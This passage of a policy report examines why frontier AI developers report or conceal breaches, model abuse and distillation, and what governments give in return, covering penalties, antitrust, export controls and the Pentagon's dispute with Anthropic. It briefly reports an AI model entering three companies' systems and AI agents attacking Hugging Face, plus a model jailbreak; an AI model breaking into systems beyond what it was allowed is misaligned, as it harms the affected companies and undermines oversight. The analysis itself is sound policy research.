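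In practice, managers do not know these probabilities, and staying silent is also risky because an employee might tell a newspaper about the breach, as happened to OpenAI in 2024. The company would then have to explain why it kept the breach secret as well as the breach itself. If the chance of exposure were 20 per cent, extra harm of more than $12.5 million would justify reporting, as would a fine of that size.

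### Laube and Böhme on audits and penalties

Laube and Böhme studied whether a government can solve this problem by requiring companies to report breaches. In their principal-agent model, a regulator (the principal) wants two identical companies (the agents) to report breaches but cannot see everything they do. The companies' computer systems are connected, so a breach at one can spread to the other.

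Each company first decides how much to spend on security. More spending makes a breach less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A company may not detect a breach. Laube and Böhme assumed in their illustrations that companies miss 20 per cent of breaches. A company that detects a breach can report it, and the authority can then advise the other company on how to protect itself.

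Reporting has a disclosure cost, which covers paperwork and any damage to reputation. The regulator audits some companies at random, and an audit always finds an unreported breach. A company that the auditors catch has to pay the disclosure cost and a fine. A company that reports pays the disclosure cost for certain. A silent company pays the larger sum only if it is audited, so it will report when

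audit probability ≥ disclosure cost ÷ (disclosure cost + fine).

If the fine equals the cost of disclosure, the regulator has to audit at least half of all companies. Laube and Böhme calculated that this would require more than 40,000 audits in Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012. Without audits, the probability of being fined is zero, so companies stay silent however large the fine is.

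This result suggests that the fines in the American state AI laws are too small to achieve much by themselves. With the $6.5 million disclosure cost from the earlier example and a $1 million fine, the regulator would have to audit about 87 per cent of companies. Laube and Böhme's formula leaves out help the reporting company receives. Counting the $4 million of expected help in the example would reduce the audit rate to about 33 per cent.

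Larger fines would reduce the number of audits needed, but an auditor in the model cannot tell whether a company hid a breach or failed to notice it, so the company pays the same fine either way. In OpenAI's Medicare case, for example, an auditor who found the break-in during the first weeks might have done so before OpenAI itself had recorded it. From mid-August, the auditor would have found that OpenAI knew about the break-in and had not told the victim.

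Frequent audits and heavy fines can also make companies spend more on security than the benefits justify. Laube and Böhme (2015) used a related model in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* and found that compulsory reporting can lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. They concluded that reporting laws make most sense when breaches spread easily, disclosure costs little, companies detect most breaches and the authority makes good use of what it learns. They thought there was too little evidence that authorities make good use of reports.

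The model fits frontier AI imperfectly. Only a handful of developers lead the field, so a regulator could audit all of them without 40,000 inspections. But it is unrealistic to expect an audit to always find a hidden breach, particularly when the intruder is a skilled foreign intelligence service. Real regulators also learn about breaches from whistleblowers, journalists and other victims, which makes staying silent riskier even without a formal audit.

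### Competitors and antitrust law

Developers also have reason to be cautious about sharing information with one another, because a warning about a breach can show a competitor which defences failed, and a warning about a dangerous capability can reveal what an unreleased model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's member agreement allows recipients to use shared information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving threat detection. That helps, but a company would struggle to prove that a competitor's engineers had used a technical detail for anything else.

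Antitrust law creates a separate problem. It prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and sharing information can be part of such an agreement. Suppose three developers share lists of suspicious accounts and all then refuse to serve the same reseller. They may be protecting their models from distillation, but the reseller could claim they had agreed to shut it out of the market.

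Courts judge many such arrangements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Just Security argues that narrow exchanges about distillation would probably pass this test, but that lawyers would have to review each one, and cautious lawyers would delay or limit it. This deterrent is better documented for AI developers than most others. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that developers were sharing only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

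The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that antitrust law should not impede legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress included an antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act. But the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Distillation campaigns often also involve false identities, so they may still qualify as threats, but a careful lawyer could reasonably hesitate to rely on the exemption. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked the two agencies for new guidance that covers distillation and other AI security risks.

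If antitrust doubts keep a developer from comparing records with other developers, it may see only part of a campaign, and its report to government will then be incomplete. These doubts do not explain why a developer would fail to call the FBI, since the FBI is not a competitor.

### Do developers publicise abuse more readily than breaches?

If concern for reputation drives disclosure, developers should be more willing to publicise abuse of their models than breaches of their own networks, because catching a Russian hacking group using its model makes a company look competent, while being hacked makes it look careless.

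The public record mostly fits this prediction. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all published reports about hostile users, usually without outside pressure to reveal the particular case. But the public learned of OpenAI's 2023 breach from a newspaper, of the recorder from a criminal case, and of the Medicare break-in from Australia's prime minister.

Some developers have disclosed incidents despite these risks. OpenAI published an account of the May 2026 malware, though this was less embarrassing because the same attack had hit many other companies. Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had entered three companies' systems is a stronger example, though it followed OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, when such admissions had become less unusual and outsiders were more likely to look for similar incidents.

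Private reports fit the prediction less well. Google and OpenAI told the FBI about Linwei Ding and the recorder, respectively, before the public knew of either case. Concern about reputation therefore seems to discourage publicity more than it discourages confidential reports, as the decision model would predict if the main downside of reporting is a leak.

The same pattern could have other causes. Developers may have more abuse to publicise, since they serve huge numbers of users and may suffer few serious breaches. Public reports of abuse can warn other companies about an attacker, while a report of a breach may reveal a weakness that the developer has not fixed. The FBI may also ask a developer to stay silent while it investigates, as it plausibly did in the recorder case.

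The need to protect an unfixed weakness cannot explain every delay in disclosure. OpenAI said only after the newspaper published the story that it had fixed the problem behind the 2023 breach, and it has not explained why the public waited 15 months. The need for protection also does not fit well with claims that OpenAI executives pressed employees to keep quiet about the German wiki incident. If those claims are true, the executives were more likely worried about the company's reputation or legal trouble.

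Fear of embarrassment and fear of lawsuits are hard to separate as reasons not to report, because the cases that embarrass a company are usually the ones that expose it to lawsuits. A better test would compare the number of cases each developer confirmed in a year with the number it published, counting abusive operations and breaches separately, but only the developers have those figures.

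## Do developers fear that a report will bring government control?

Fines, lawsuits and bad publicity would leave a developer in charge of its own business. A report of a foreign state's break-in could cost it more than that if officials responded by taking over its security or deciding who could use its models. The argument that this prospect keeps developers quiet has four steps:

1. A report that a foreign state has broken in shows that a private company cannot protect something vital to national security.
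2. Officials who believe this will seek control over the company's security, staff or releases, or over the company itself.
3. They have the legal power to take that control.
4. Developers expect all this, so they tell the government less.

There is little direct evidence that fear of government control has stopped any developer from reporting a break-in. The government has strong powers and used two of them against Anthropic in 2026, but neither action followed a report of a break-in.

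### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned OpenAI's board about foreign spies in a 2023 memo, later published the best-known argument that weak security would lead the government to get involved. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex mental work at least as well as people. He expected superintelligence, or systems much smarter than humans, to follow soon afterwards, and thought a lead of a few months could decide a war.

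If the stakes were that high, China's intelligence service might make stealing model weights its top priority. Aschenbrenner thought a private company probably could not defend itself against that without help from American intelligence agencies and physical protection for its data centres. Its researchers would also have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and less freedom to leave.

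Aschenbrenner thought security alone was almost a sufficient reason for a government project. He also thought it fairly likely that discovering Chinese spies inside the AI companies would help trigger one.

He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, and compared their likely relationship with the government to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not expect outright nationalisation. A developer could therefore keep its shareholders and still lose control of its hiring, research and releases.

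*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) gave a similar warning to *Situational Awareness*, describing all the leading American developers as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It also noted that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI.

### Would a break-in prove that private security had failed?

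A single break-in would be weak evidence that AI developers need government control, unless the intruders reached something important. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 exposed a weakness that the company could have fixed without government help. A foreign state's theft of a leading model's weights would be much stronger evidence.

Even then, officials would have to show that the government could do better. Government networks are also vulnerable. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month assessment in which CISA's staff imitated a foreign state's hackers and attacked a federal civilian agency. The staff compromised the agency's network and looked for ways into other systems.

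Officials also know much about developers' weaknesses already. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its defences were not enough against the most sophisticated state-backed hackers, and the government has not taken over its security. A confirmed theft would probably have more political effect than that admission, because it would give Congress a specific loss to respond to.

### Would officials then want control?

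*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes that governments take over every technology they need for war. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but private companies produce most of these, and the government is just one of their customers. The paper argues that large-scale nationalisation is expensive and unnecessary for keeping national secrets.

Aschenbrenner prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons. Private companies help make the parts, but the government does not let them possess a finished weapon. AI models resemble weapons in that a thief with enough computing power could use stolen weights almost immediately, whereas a country that steals the design of a power station still has to build it. But ordinary businesses use AI models every day, so a government takeover would disrupt far more of the economy than government control of nuclear weapons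 does.

*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a different objection, that the essay helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. If officials come to see AI mainly as a contest between nations, they may be more likely to respond to a later theft with military methods.

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumption in Aschenbrenner's essay that AGI could arrive by 2027. The date matters less to a developer deciding whether to report a break-in, because officials can intervene well before anyone builds AGI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) later compared the essay's forecasts with events and found that commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

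Government control can also take many forms short of a takeover. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regulators and industry bodies that set them up believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The strictest model Mitch and colleagues outline for AI would let a regulator inspect developers, test their networks and suspend their operations, but the companies would stay in private hands. After a serious theft, compulsory inspections therefore seem more likely than a Manhattan Project, though developers might dislike inspections too.

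### What legal powers does the government have?

The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that President Biden used to demand information from AI developers, also allows much stronger measures. The president can compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence, and can control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government might use its power over distribution to claim most of the country's advanced computing capacity. Private developers could then be unable to train frontier models, even without a formal ban or the seizure of their companies.

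Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before foreigners receive a technology. Showing a controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Supply-chain laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it thinks could expose sensitive systems to sabotage or spying.

| Power | What it allows | Use against Anthropic in 2026 | Important limit |
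|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Compulsory contracts and control over essential resources | Threatened in February | The purpose must be national defence |
| Export controls | A licence requirement for foreign access | Applied to two models in June | The restrictions concern foreign access |
| Supply-chain designation | Exclusion from sensitive government systems | Imposed in March | Officials must first consider less intrusive measures |

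A government that can use these powers to cut off a developer's access to customers or computing power can demand security changes in return for restoring it, though none of the powers was designed to put officials in charge of a private company's security.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Until 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

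The two sides began to disagree that autumn, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he became alarmed after the January 2026 raid in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had asked Palantir, a military contractor, whether the operation used Anthropic's AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the question routine. Michael worried that the software might refuse an instruction or stop working during a future raid.

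On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

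Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. The Pentagon followed with two letters dated 3 March, each based on a different supply-chain law, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

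The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael. In its conclusion, he objected to Anthropic's terms of service, its alleged demand for a role in operational decisions, its questions about a military operation, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He did not mention a foreign break-in there.

Anthropic's threat reports seem to have played little or no part in the designation. Hegseth said nothing at the February meeting about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to compromise, according to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute. He could have cited two recent disclosures to argue that Anthropic could not protect its models. In November 2025 the company had published its account of GTG-1002, the hacking group that used Claude. Shortly before the meeting, it had also accused three Chinese companies of distilling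 Claude on a huge scale, as Open Magazine's *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions* noted.

The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond. The court also held that the designation violated the law the Pentagon had based it on. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic.

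That ruling concerned only one of the two laws. Michael insisted afterwards that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

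On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed similar rulings before.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving foreign nationals access to them. The requirement applied to them anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

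Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night. Anthropic probably could not tell quickly enough which users were foreign nationals. The order therefore affected releases and staff as well as exports, without a formal takeover.

The Commerce Department probably relied on a power to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. The letters are not public, so other developers could not read the government's reasons and work out how to avoid a similar order.

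Concern about a jailbreak seems to have prompted the order. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found that they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon then took the finding to the White House. Some reports indicated that Amazon had told Anthropic first. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, but it also sold competing models.

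In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said it believed someone had shared "one potential jailbreak" with the government. It argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the jailbreak allowed. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal for any model built to write secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, told Roytburg that the usual response to a jailbreak was to tell the company and let it fix the problem.

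This is the closest known case to what developers might fear. The White House learned of a weakness in one of Anthropic's models, and the government made Anthropic withdraw the model. But the weakness was in the model's safeguards, and nobody had stolen anything. The information came from Amazon, so Anthropic could not have kept it from the government by staying silent. If Anthropic had reported the finding itself, along with its evidence about other models, it might have had a better chance of persuading officials that the danger was minor.

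Other developers could reasonably worry that the order faced so few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. A developer that trusts the FBI with a confidential report may still worry that another department could learn of it and act alone.

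Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored the models the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Developers could see how damaging the order was, but they could not tell what would have prevented it.

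### The executive order on access before release

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates the order to 2 June. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It stated that it did not impose a licensing requirement.

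The Commerce Department's letter made the voluntary framework seem less optional. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. A developer that has seen officials shut down a competitor's models may be reluctant to refuse a government request, even if it has a legal right to.

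The reason for the executive order is less clear. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced eight weeks earlier, may have influenced it. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model before letting outsiders use it. Those briefings may have shown officials why early access would be useful, but this is a guess based mainly on timing. No developer's report of a foreign break-in is known to have played a part.

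If the briefings did contribute, developers might conclude that telling officials about a powerful model invites oversight. The government's immediate response was friendlier, though. The White House held talks with Anthropic in April that the company called constructive, and the NSA reportedly began using Mythos while the Pentagon was still trying to remove Claude from its systems.

### Have developers said less because of this?

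Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both spoke publicly in 2026 about the possibility of nationalisation. Their remarks aren't evidence that developers hide break-ins to avoid it.

Mitch and colleagues, who interviewed people in government and the AI industry, provide the closest expert support for the idea that developers avoid reporting break-ins for fear of government control. They suggested that AI companies might hesitate to let government experts test their networks, partly because any weaknesses found could lead to more government scrutiny. A company with that worry would have a similar reason not to report a break-in. However, they described the concern about testing as a possible one and did not identify a company that had acted on it.

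After the export-control order, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that such interventions have a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. He was talking about releases, and a company that delays a product could still report a theft.

No developer is publicly known to have withheld a report for fear of government control. OpenAI's executives reportedly kept the 2023 breach from the FBI because they thought the hacker was a private individual. That decision also came before *Situational Awareness* and the government's actions against Anthropic. OpenAI has not fully explained why it took four weeks after recording the Medicare break-in to tell Australia about it. Fear of control may have contributed to the delay, but so may slow investigation or embarrassment.

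The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the fear has no effect. A company that delayed or withheld a report for this reason would gain nothing by saying so, and its lawyers would probably advise managers not to write the reason down. Former employees or internal emails could reveal it, but so far the public accounts of OpenAI's delays have pointed to other explanations.

Developers' actions after June 2026 are better evidence, and they suggest that fear of government control did not strongly discourage disclosure. Anthropic had particular reason to stay quiet because the government had punished it twice, but on 30 July it disclosed that Claude had broken into three companies' systems, and in September it published a long report on state-linked misuse. When OpenAI found the hidden recorder in its conference room that autumn, it called the FBI within days.

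These cases suggest that fear of government control does not generally stop developers from reporting. But none of them involved a foreign state stealing a model's weights, which is when a developer would have most to fear, so they offer little evidence of what developers would do after such a theft.

Developers have also asked the government to become more involved in their security. In March 2025 Anthropic recommended "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies", according to Mitch and colleagues. It wanted classified and unclassified channels for sharing information about threats, and faster security clearances for people in the industry. This suggests that Anthropic was not trying to keep the intelligence agencies at a distance.

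Companies can welcome government help without wanting government supervision. An Anthropic employee with a security clearance could read a warning about Chinese hackers, and the company could still decide how to respond. Anthropic would have less choice if the government posted its own staff in the company's data centres.

Recruiting former intelligence officers is similarly ambiguous. In 2025, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, as Constantin reported. These recruits know whom to call and can explain how an agency is likely to react, which should make reporting less frightening, but they can also help a company handle spies by itself.

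As long as Anthropic keeps its facility clearance, it must report possible espionage to the FBI, so it could not lawfully withhold such a report for fear of government control.

### Could silence bring harsher control?

Fear of government control may lead some developers to report a theft rather than hide it. Officials might respond to a prompt report with help and a few new requirements. If officials later learned that the company had hidden the theft, they would have to deal with the deception as well.

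A simple calculation shows when silence would be the safer choice. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of harsh controls if it reports a theft, and a 40 per cent chance if officials discover that it kept quiet. These figures are only illustrative. Silence carries a lower risk only if

probability of discovery × 40% < 10%,

which means the chance of discovery must be below 25 per cent.

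The chance of discovery could easily be higher than that if a foreign state stole the weights. American intelligence agencies spy on the governments most likely to do so, and may learn of the theft that way. An employee might tell a journalist, or the stolen model might turn up in use abroad. A company's managers would struggle to estimate these chances because they do not know what the NSA can see.

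The calculation leaves out what managers could gain by delaying a report. They might accept a higher risk of harsh controls later if silence let them first finish a stock-market listing or release a model. It also leaves out the damage that an early warning could prevent. If the FBI or NSA helped stop the thieves from taking more, officials would have less reason to impose controls.

There is also little evidence that concealment brings harsher control. The Medicare case offers some support, since Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI's notice came late, and his government now plans AI legislation. But Australia might have wanted new laws even if OpenAI had reported promptly, because an American company's AI had broken into a government system.

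The Pentagon dispute shows more clearly how officials might argue. In May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust, and said the Pentagon had chosen the supply-chain designation because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government made that argument against a company that had disagreed openly. A developer that had hidden the theft of a model used by the military would give officials a much better reason to distrust it.

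Officials could also use a developer's report against it, even if it reported the intrusion promptly. One of the two supply-chain laws defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system. A foreign state's tampering with a model would fit that definition far better than Anthropic's restrictions on the use of its models did. But before excluding a developer, officials must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A developer that had reported the intrusion and let the government check its repairs could argue that this cooperation is an alternative to exclusion. Officials would have little reason to accept assurances from a developer that had hidden the intrusion.

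## What does the government give back?

A developer is more likely to report a break-in if it expects useful help in return. The FBI has shown that it will arrest a suspect it can reach. Three agencies issued a detailed public warning about distillation, but only in September 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI complained to Congress. It is much less clear whether the government gives developers private warnings about the hackers and spies targeting them.

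### How to recognise a return

Officials often describe their dealings with AI companies as "collaboration" or "partnership", which could mean anything from a courtesy call to telling a company that one of its employees is a spy. Checking whether the government gives something back requires a narrower definition. A government action counts as a return if it follows a developer's report, reaches the developer or affects the attacker, and provides something the developer could not easily have got on its own. Timing alone does not prove that the report caused the action, so the best evidence is a statement by the company or the agency that connects the two.

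| Return | What would prove it | Best public example involving an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | A dated reply from the authority | Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its Medicare portal five days after OpenAI's email |
| Investigation or arrest | Court records, or a statement by the company | The FBI's arrest in the OpenAI recorder case, October 2026 |
| General warning | A published advisory | The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation, September 2026 |
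| Intelligence specific to the developer | A statement that a particular warning arrived | None public |
| Action against the attacker | Charges, sanctions or a formal protest | The charge in the recorder case; for distillation, the State Department's message to Beijing, April 2026 |
| Legal protection for the reporter | A statute or official guidance | The information-sharing law of 2015, due to expire on 11 December 2026 |

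Even a simple acknowledgement has some value, because the developer learns that the right office has the report and where to send any later findings. American agencies normally send such replies privately. The Australian reply is public only because a minister released the correspondence.

The fastest public reply to any developer came from Representative John Moolenaar, who responded to OpenAI's memo about DeepSeek the same day. OpenAI could tell from his reply that it had an ally in Congress, but not whether anyone would investigate.

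### Arrests

OpenAI clearly benefited from the government's help in the recorder case. Its spokesperson said the company was grateful to the agents and prosecutors "who moved quickly to make an arrest", according to ABC News. OpenAI could not have detained the suspect or searched his computer itself. Google also got a quick response after it referred Linwei Ding to the authorities, although his conviction took another two years.

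In both cases the company could name an employee who lived in the United States, and it had logs and camera footage to support the accusation. Developers usually have much less to offer the FBI about state-linked accounts. They may have only prompts, payment details and a VPN address, and the users are probably abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI describe bans and notices to authorities in their reports on such accounts, but no arrests.

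Prosecutors may still have charged a foreign hacker on the basis of a developer's records. The public might not be able to tell, because prosecutors do not have to reveal who first alerted them. The complaint in the recorder case, for example, did not name OpenAI. An indictment would also achieve less against a suspect living in Russia or China, since neither country is likely to extradite its own citizens.

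Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 was less encouraging, because there is no public sign that its report to law enforcement helped identify OpenAI's agents as the attackers.

### The promise in NSTM-4

A White House promise from April 2026 is the best test of whether the government shares information about distillation in return. In NSTM-4, the memorandum that accused foreign entities of distilling American models, Michael Kratsios committed the administration to telling American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, "including the tactics employed and actors involved", as quoted by Just Security. The promise is specific enough for outsiders to check at least part of it.

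Kratsios was vaguer about who would do the work. He addressed the memorandum to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* describes it as a policy statement rather than a binding regulation. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* lists the promised steps but mentions no lead agency, deadline or channel for any of them. Because every department shares the commitment, each could easily leave the work to the others. A commentary in Lawfare the following week welcomed the speed of the response but was "sadly, underwhelmed" by the actions.

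Several possible channels appeared over the next few months. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, by early July, according to Legis1. He also signed NSPM-11 in June, a memorandum on AI in national security that offered partnerships to "willing private-sector companies" to help secure American AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the memorandum also directed agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them.

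Congress was considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a confidential channel for developers to report to officials. Just Security presumes that officials would also use it to send information back. As the article describes the bill, though, they would not have to, so a developer could report regularly and receive nothing.

### What the September advisory gave developers

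The government first shared substantial information publicly on 8 September 2026, 138 days after NSTM-4. The NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and described their methods in detail. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory cited NSTM-4. The White House had promised to share information about tactics and actors, and the advisory contained both, so it kept its promise in a literal sense.

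Some of the information the agencies reported had come from developers. The agencies reported that MiniMax had redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, a finding Anthropic had published in February. They also relied on industry disclosures to show that proxy networks could run tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic learned nothing new from its own findings, but a smaller developer that had not followed the earlier reports might have.

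Other parts were probably more useful. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and listed which American models each company had used. DeepSeek, for example, had drawn on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Moonshot had allegedly distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

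No developer could have assembled that list alone, because each sees only the traffic to its own models. A government agency that hears from all of them can combine what they know and share the result with them. This may be the most valuable thing it can do about distillation without using secret sources.

The agencies may have used secret sources too. They described central systems that route requests across many models and providers, automatically remove identifying data and choose the cheapest path. They also said StepFun shared pools of employees' accounts and spread the work among them. A developer can see requests arrive but would struggle to see how the sender's software chose the route. The agencies could have learned this from intercepted messages or an informant, although leaked code or a cooperative reseller might also explain it.

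A developer would particularly want to know whether the Chinese government was behind the campaigns, but the agencies said little about this. They wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld points out they presented as an inference, without direct evidence that the state had directed anything. The NSA is better placed than any company to know, so either it did not know or it would not say in public.

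The agencies' advice on defence was mixed. They told developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic, at least, was already doing similar things. They also suggested giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, because a distiller that knew would switch accounts.

Publishing that last suggestion partly defeated its purpose. Chinese developers can read the American advisory, and they now know to test whether the answers they receive have gotten worse. Ordinary customers with heavy workloads may also wonder whether a developer has mistaken them for distillers. A private briefing would have avoided both problems but reached fewer companies.

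The advisory, issued in September 2026, also came late for the models it covered. The agencies said that the campaigns had been running since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese companies had already used the results to train several models. The warning could still help developers protect their next models.

### Private warnings to developers

In return, developers have asked most for intelligence about threats specific to them. An example would be an NSA warning that a foreign service was preparing to recruit one of a company's engineers. No agency is publicly known to have given a frontier developer such a warning, but there are signs of programmes that could deliver one.

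In 2024 the NSA told The Washington Times (2025) that its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with companies to guard against foreign hackers, was pursuing a new effort with "select AI firms". In May 2025 Helen Toner told a congressional committee that intelligence agencies had made "some early efforts" to share threat information with AI companies, much as they already did with defence contractors. Toner said officials were trying to find unclassified ways to warn the companies about incoming attacks, which suggests that secrecy was already an obstacle.

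Anthropic and OpenAI asked for more intelligence sharing, which implies that they were getting less than they wanted. The earlier efforts may still have produced something, but Kratsios would have had little reason to promise better sharing in April 2026 if the existing arrangements had been working well.

Since then, the NSA has made the strongest public claim to be helping. According to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), the agency said on 8 December 2026 that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the companies' models, research and people, and that it was working with the companies to defend against them. The agency did not say which companies it was helping, when it had begun or what it had told them.

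The NSA had another reason to make the statement. Reuters had reported that the agency was weighing sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that AI developers had paused work in the field under pressure from it. The statement appeared to respond to such reports, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). In it, the NSA denied that it was slowing advances in technology. An agency facing that accusation would naturally stress its help to the same companies, however large or small.

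No developer appears to have said publicly that it received intelligence because of NSTM-4. Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, published before the memorandum, mentions notices to the authorities but nothing received from them.

### Sanctions and legal protection

The government can also help a developer by punishing the attacker. Its most concrete step against distillation in the spring of 2026 was the State Department's message to Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September by threatening sanctions against Chinese companies that distil American models, KEYT reported. A credible threat might deter some distillers, but it loses credibility if the Treasury never acts on it.

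Officials could accept every fact in a developer's report and still hesitate to penalize anyone. The Next Web noted that China wanted the United States to remove more than 1,000 Chinese companies from its trade blacklists, so any new listing could complicate a wider negotiation. A 2023 act allows sanctions for stealing trade secrets, but it is unclear whether the answers a model gives to a paying user count as trade secrets.

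Unlike the other returns, legal protection has to come from Congress before a company decides to report. The 2015 information-sharing law gives developers some protection for as long as Congress keeps renewing it. In the September advisory, the agencies called for "effective information-sharing" between government, industry and allied nations, CyberScoop reported. SecureWorld noted that they did not say who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

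SecureWorld also thought competing developers had no established way to share information with one another. This overlooks the Frontier Model Forum's pilot, but the criticism applies well to sharing with government.

### Why returns may be slow or invisible

The NSA may know a great deal about an attack and still have to withhold what it knows. Suppose it had learned from an informant in a Chinese company that someone was about to steal a model's weights. A precise warning could lead the developer to close the account the thieves were using, and the thieves might then identify the informant. A vaguer warning could protect the informant but would be less useful to the developer.

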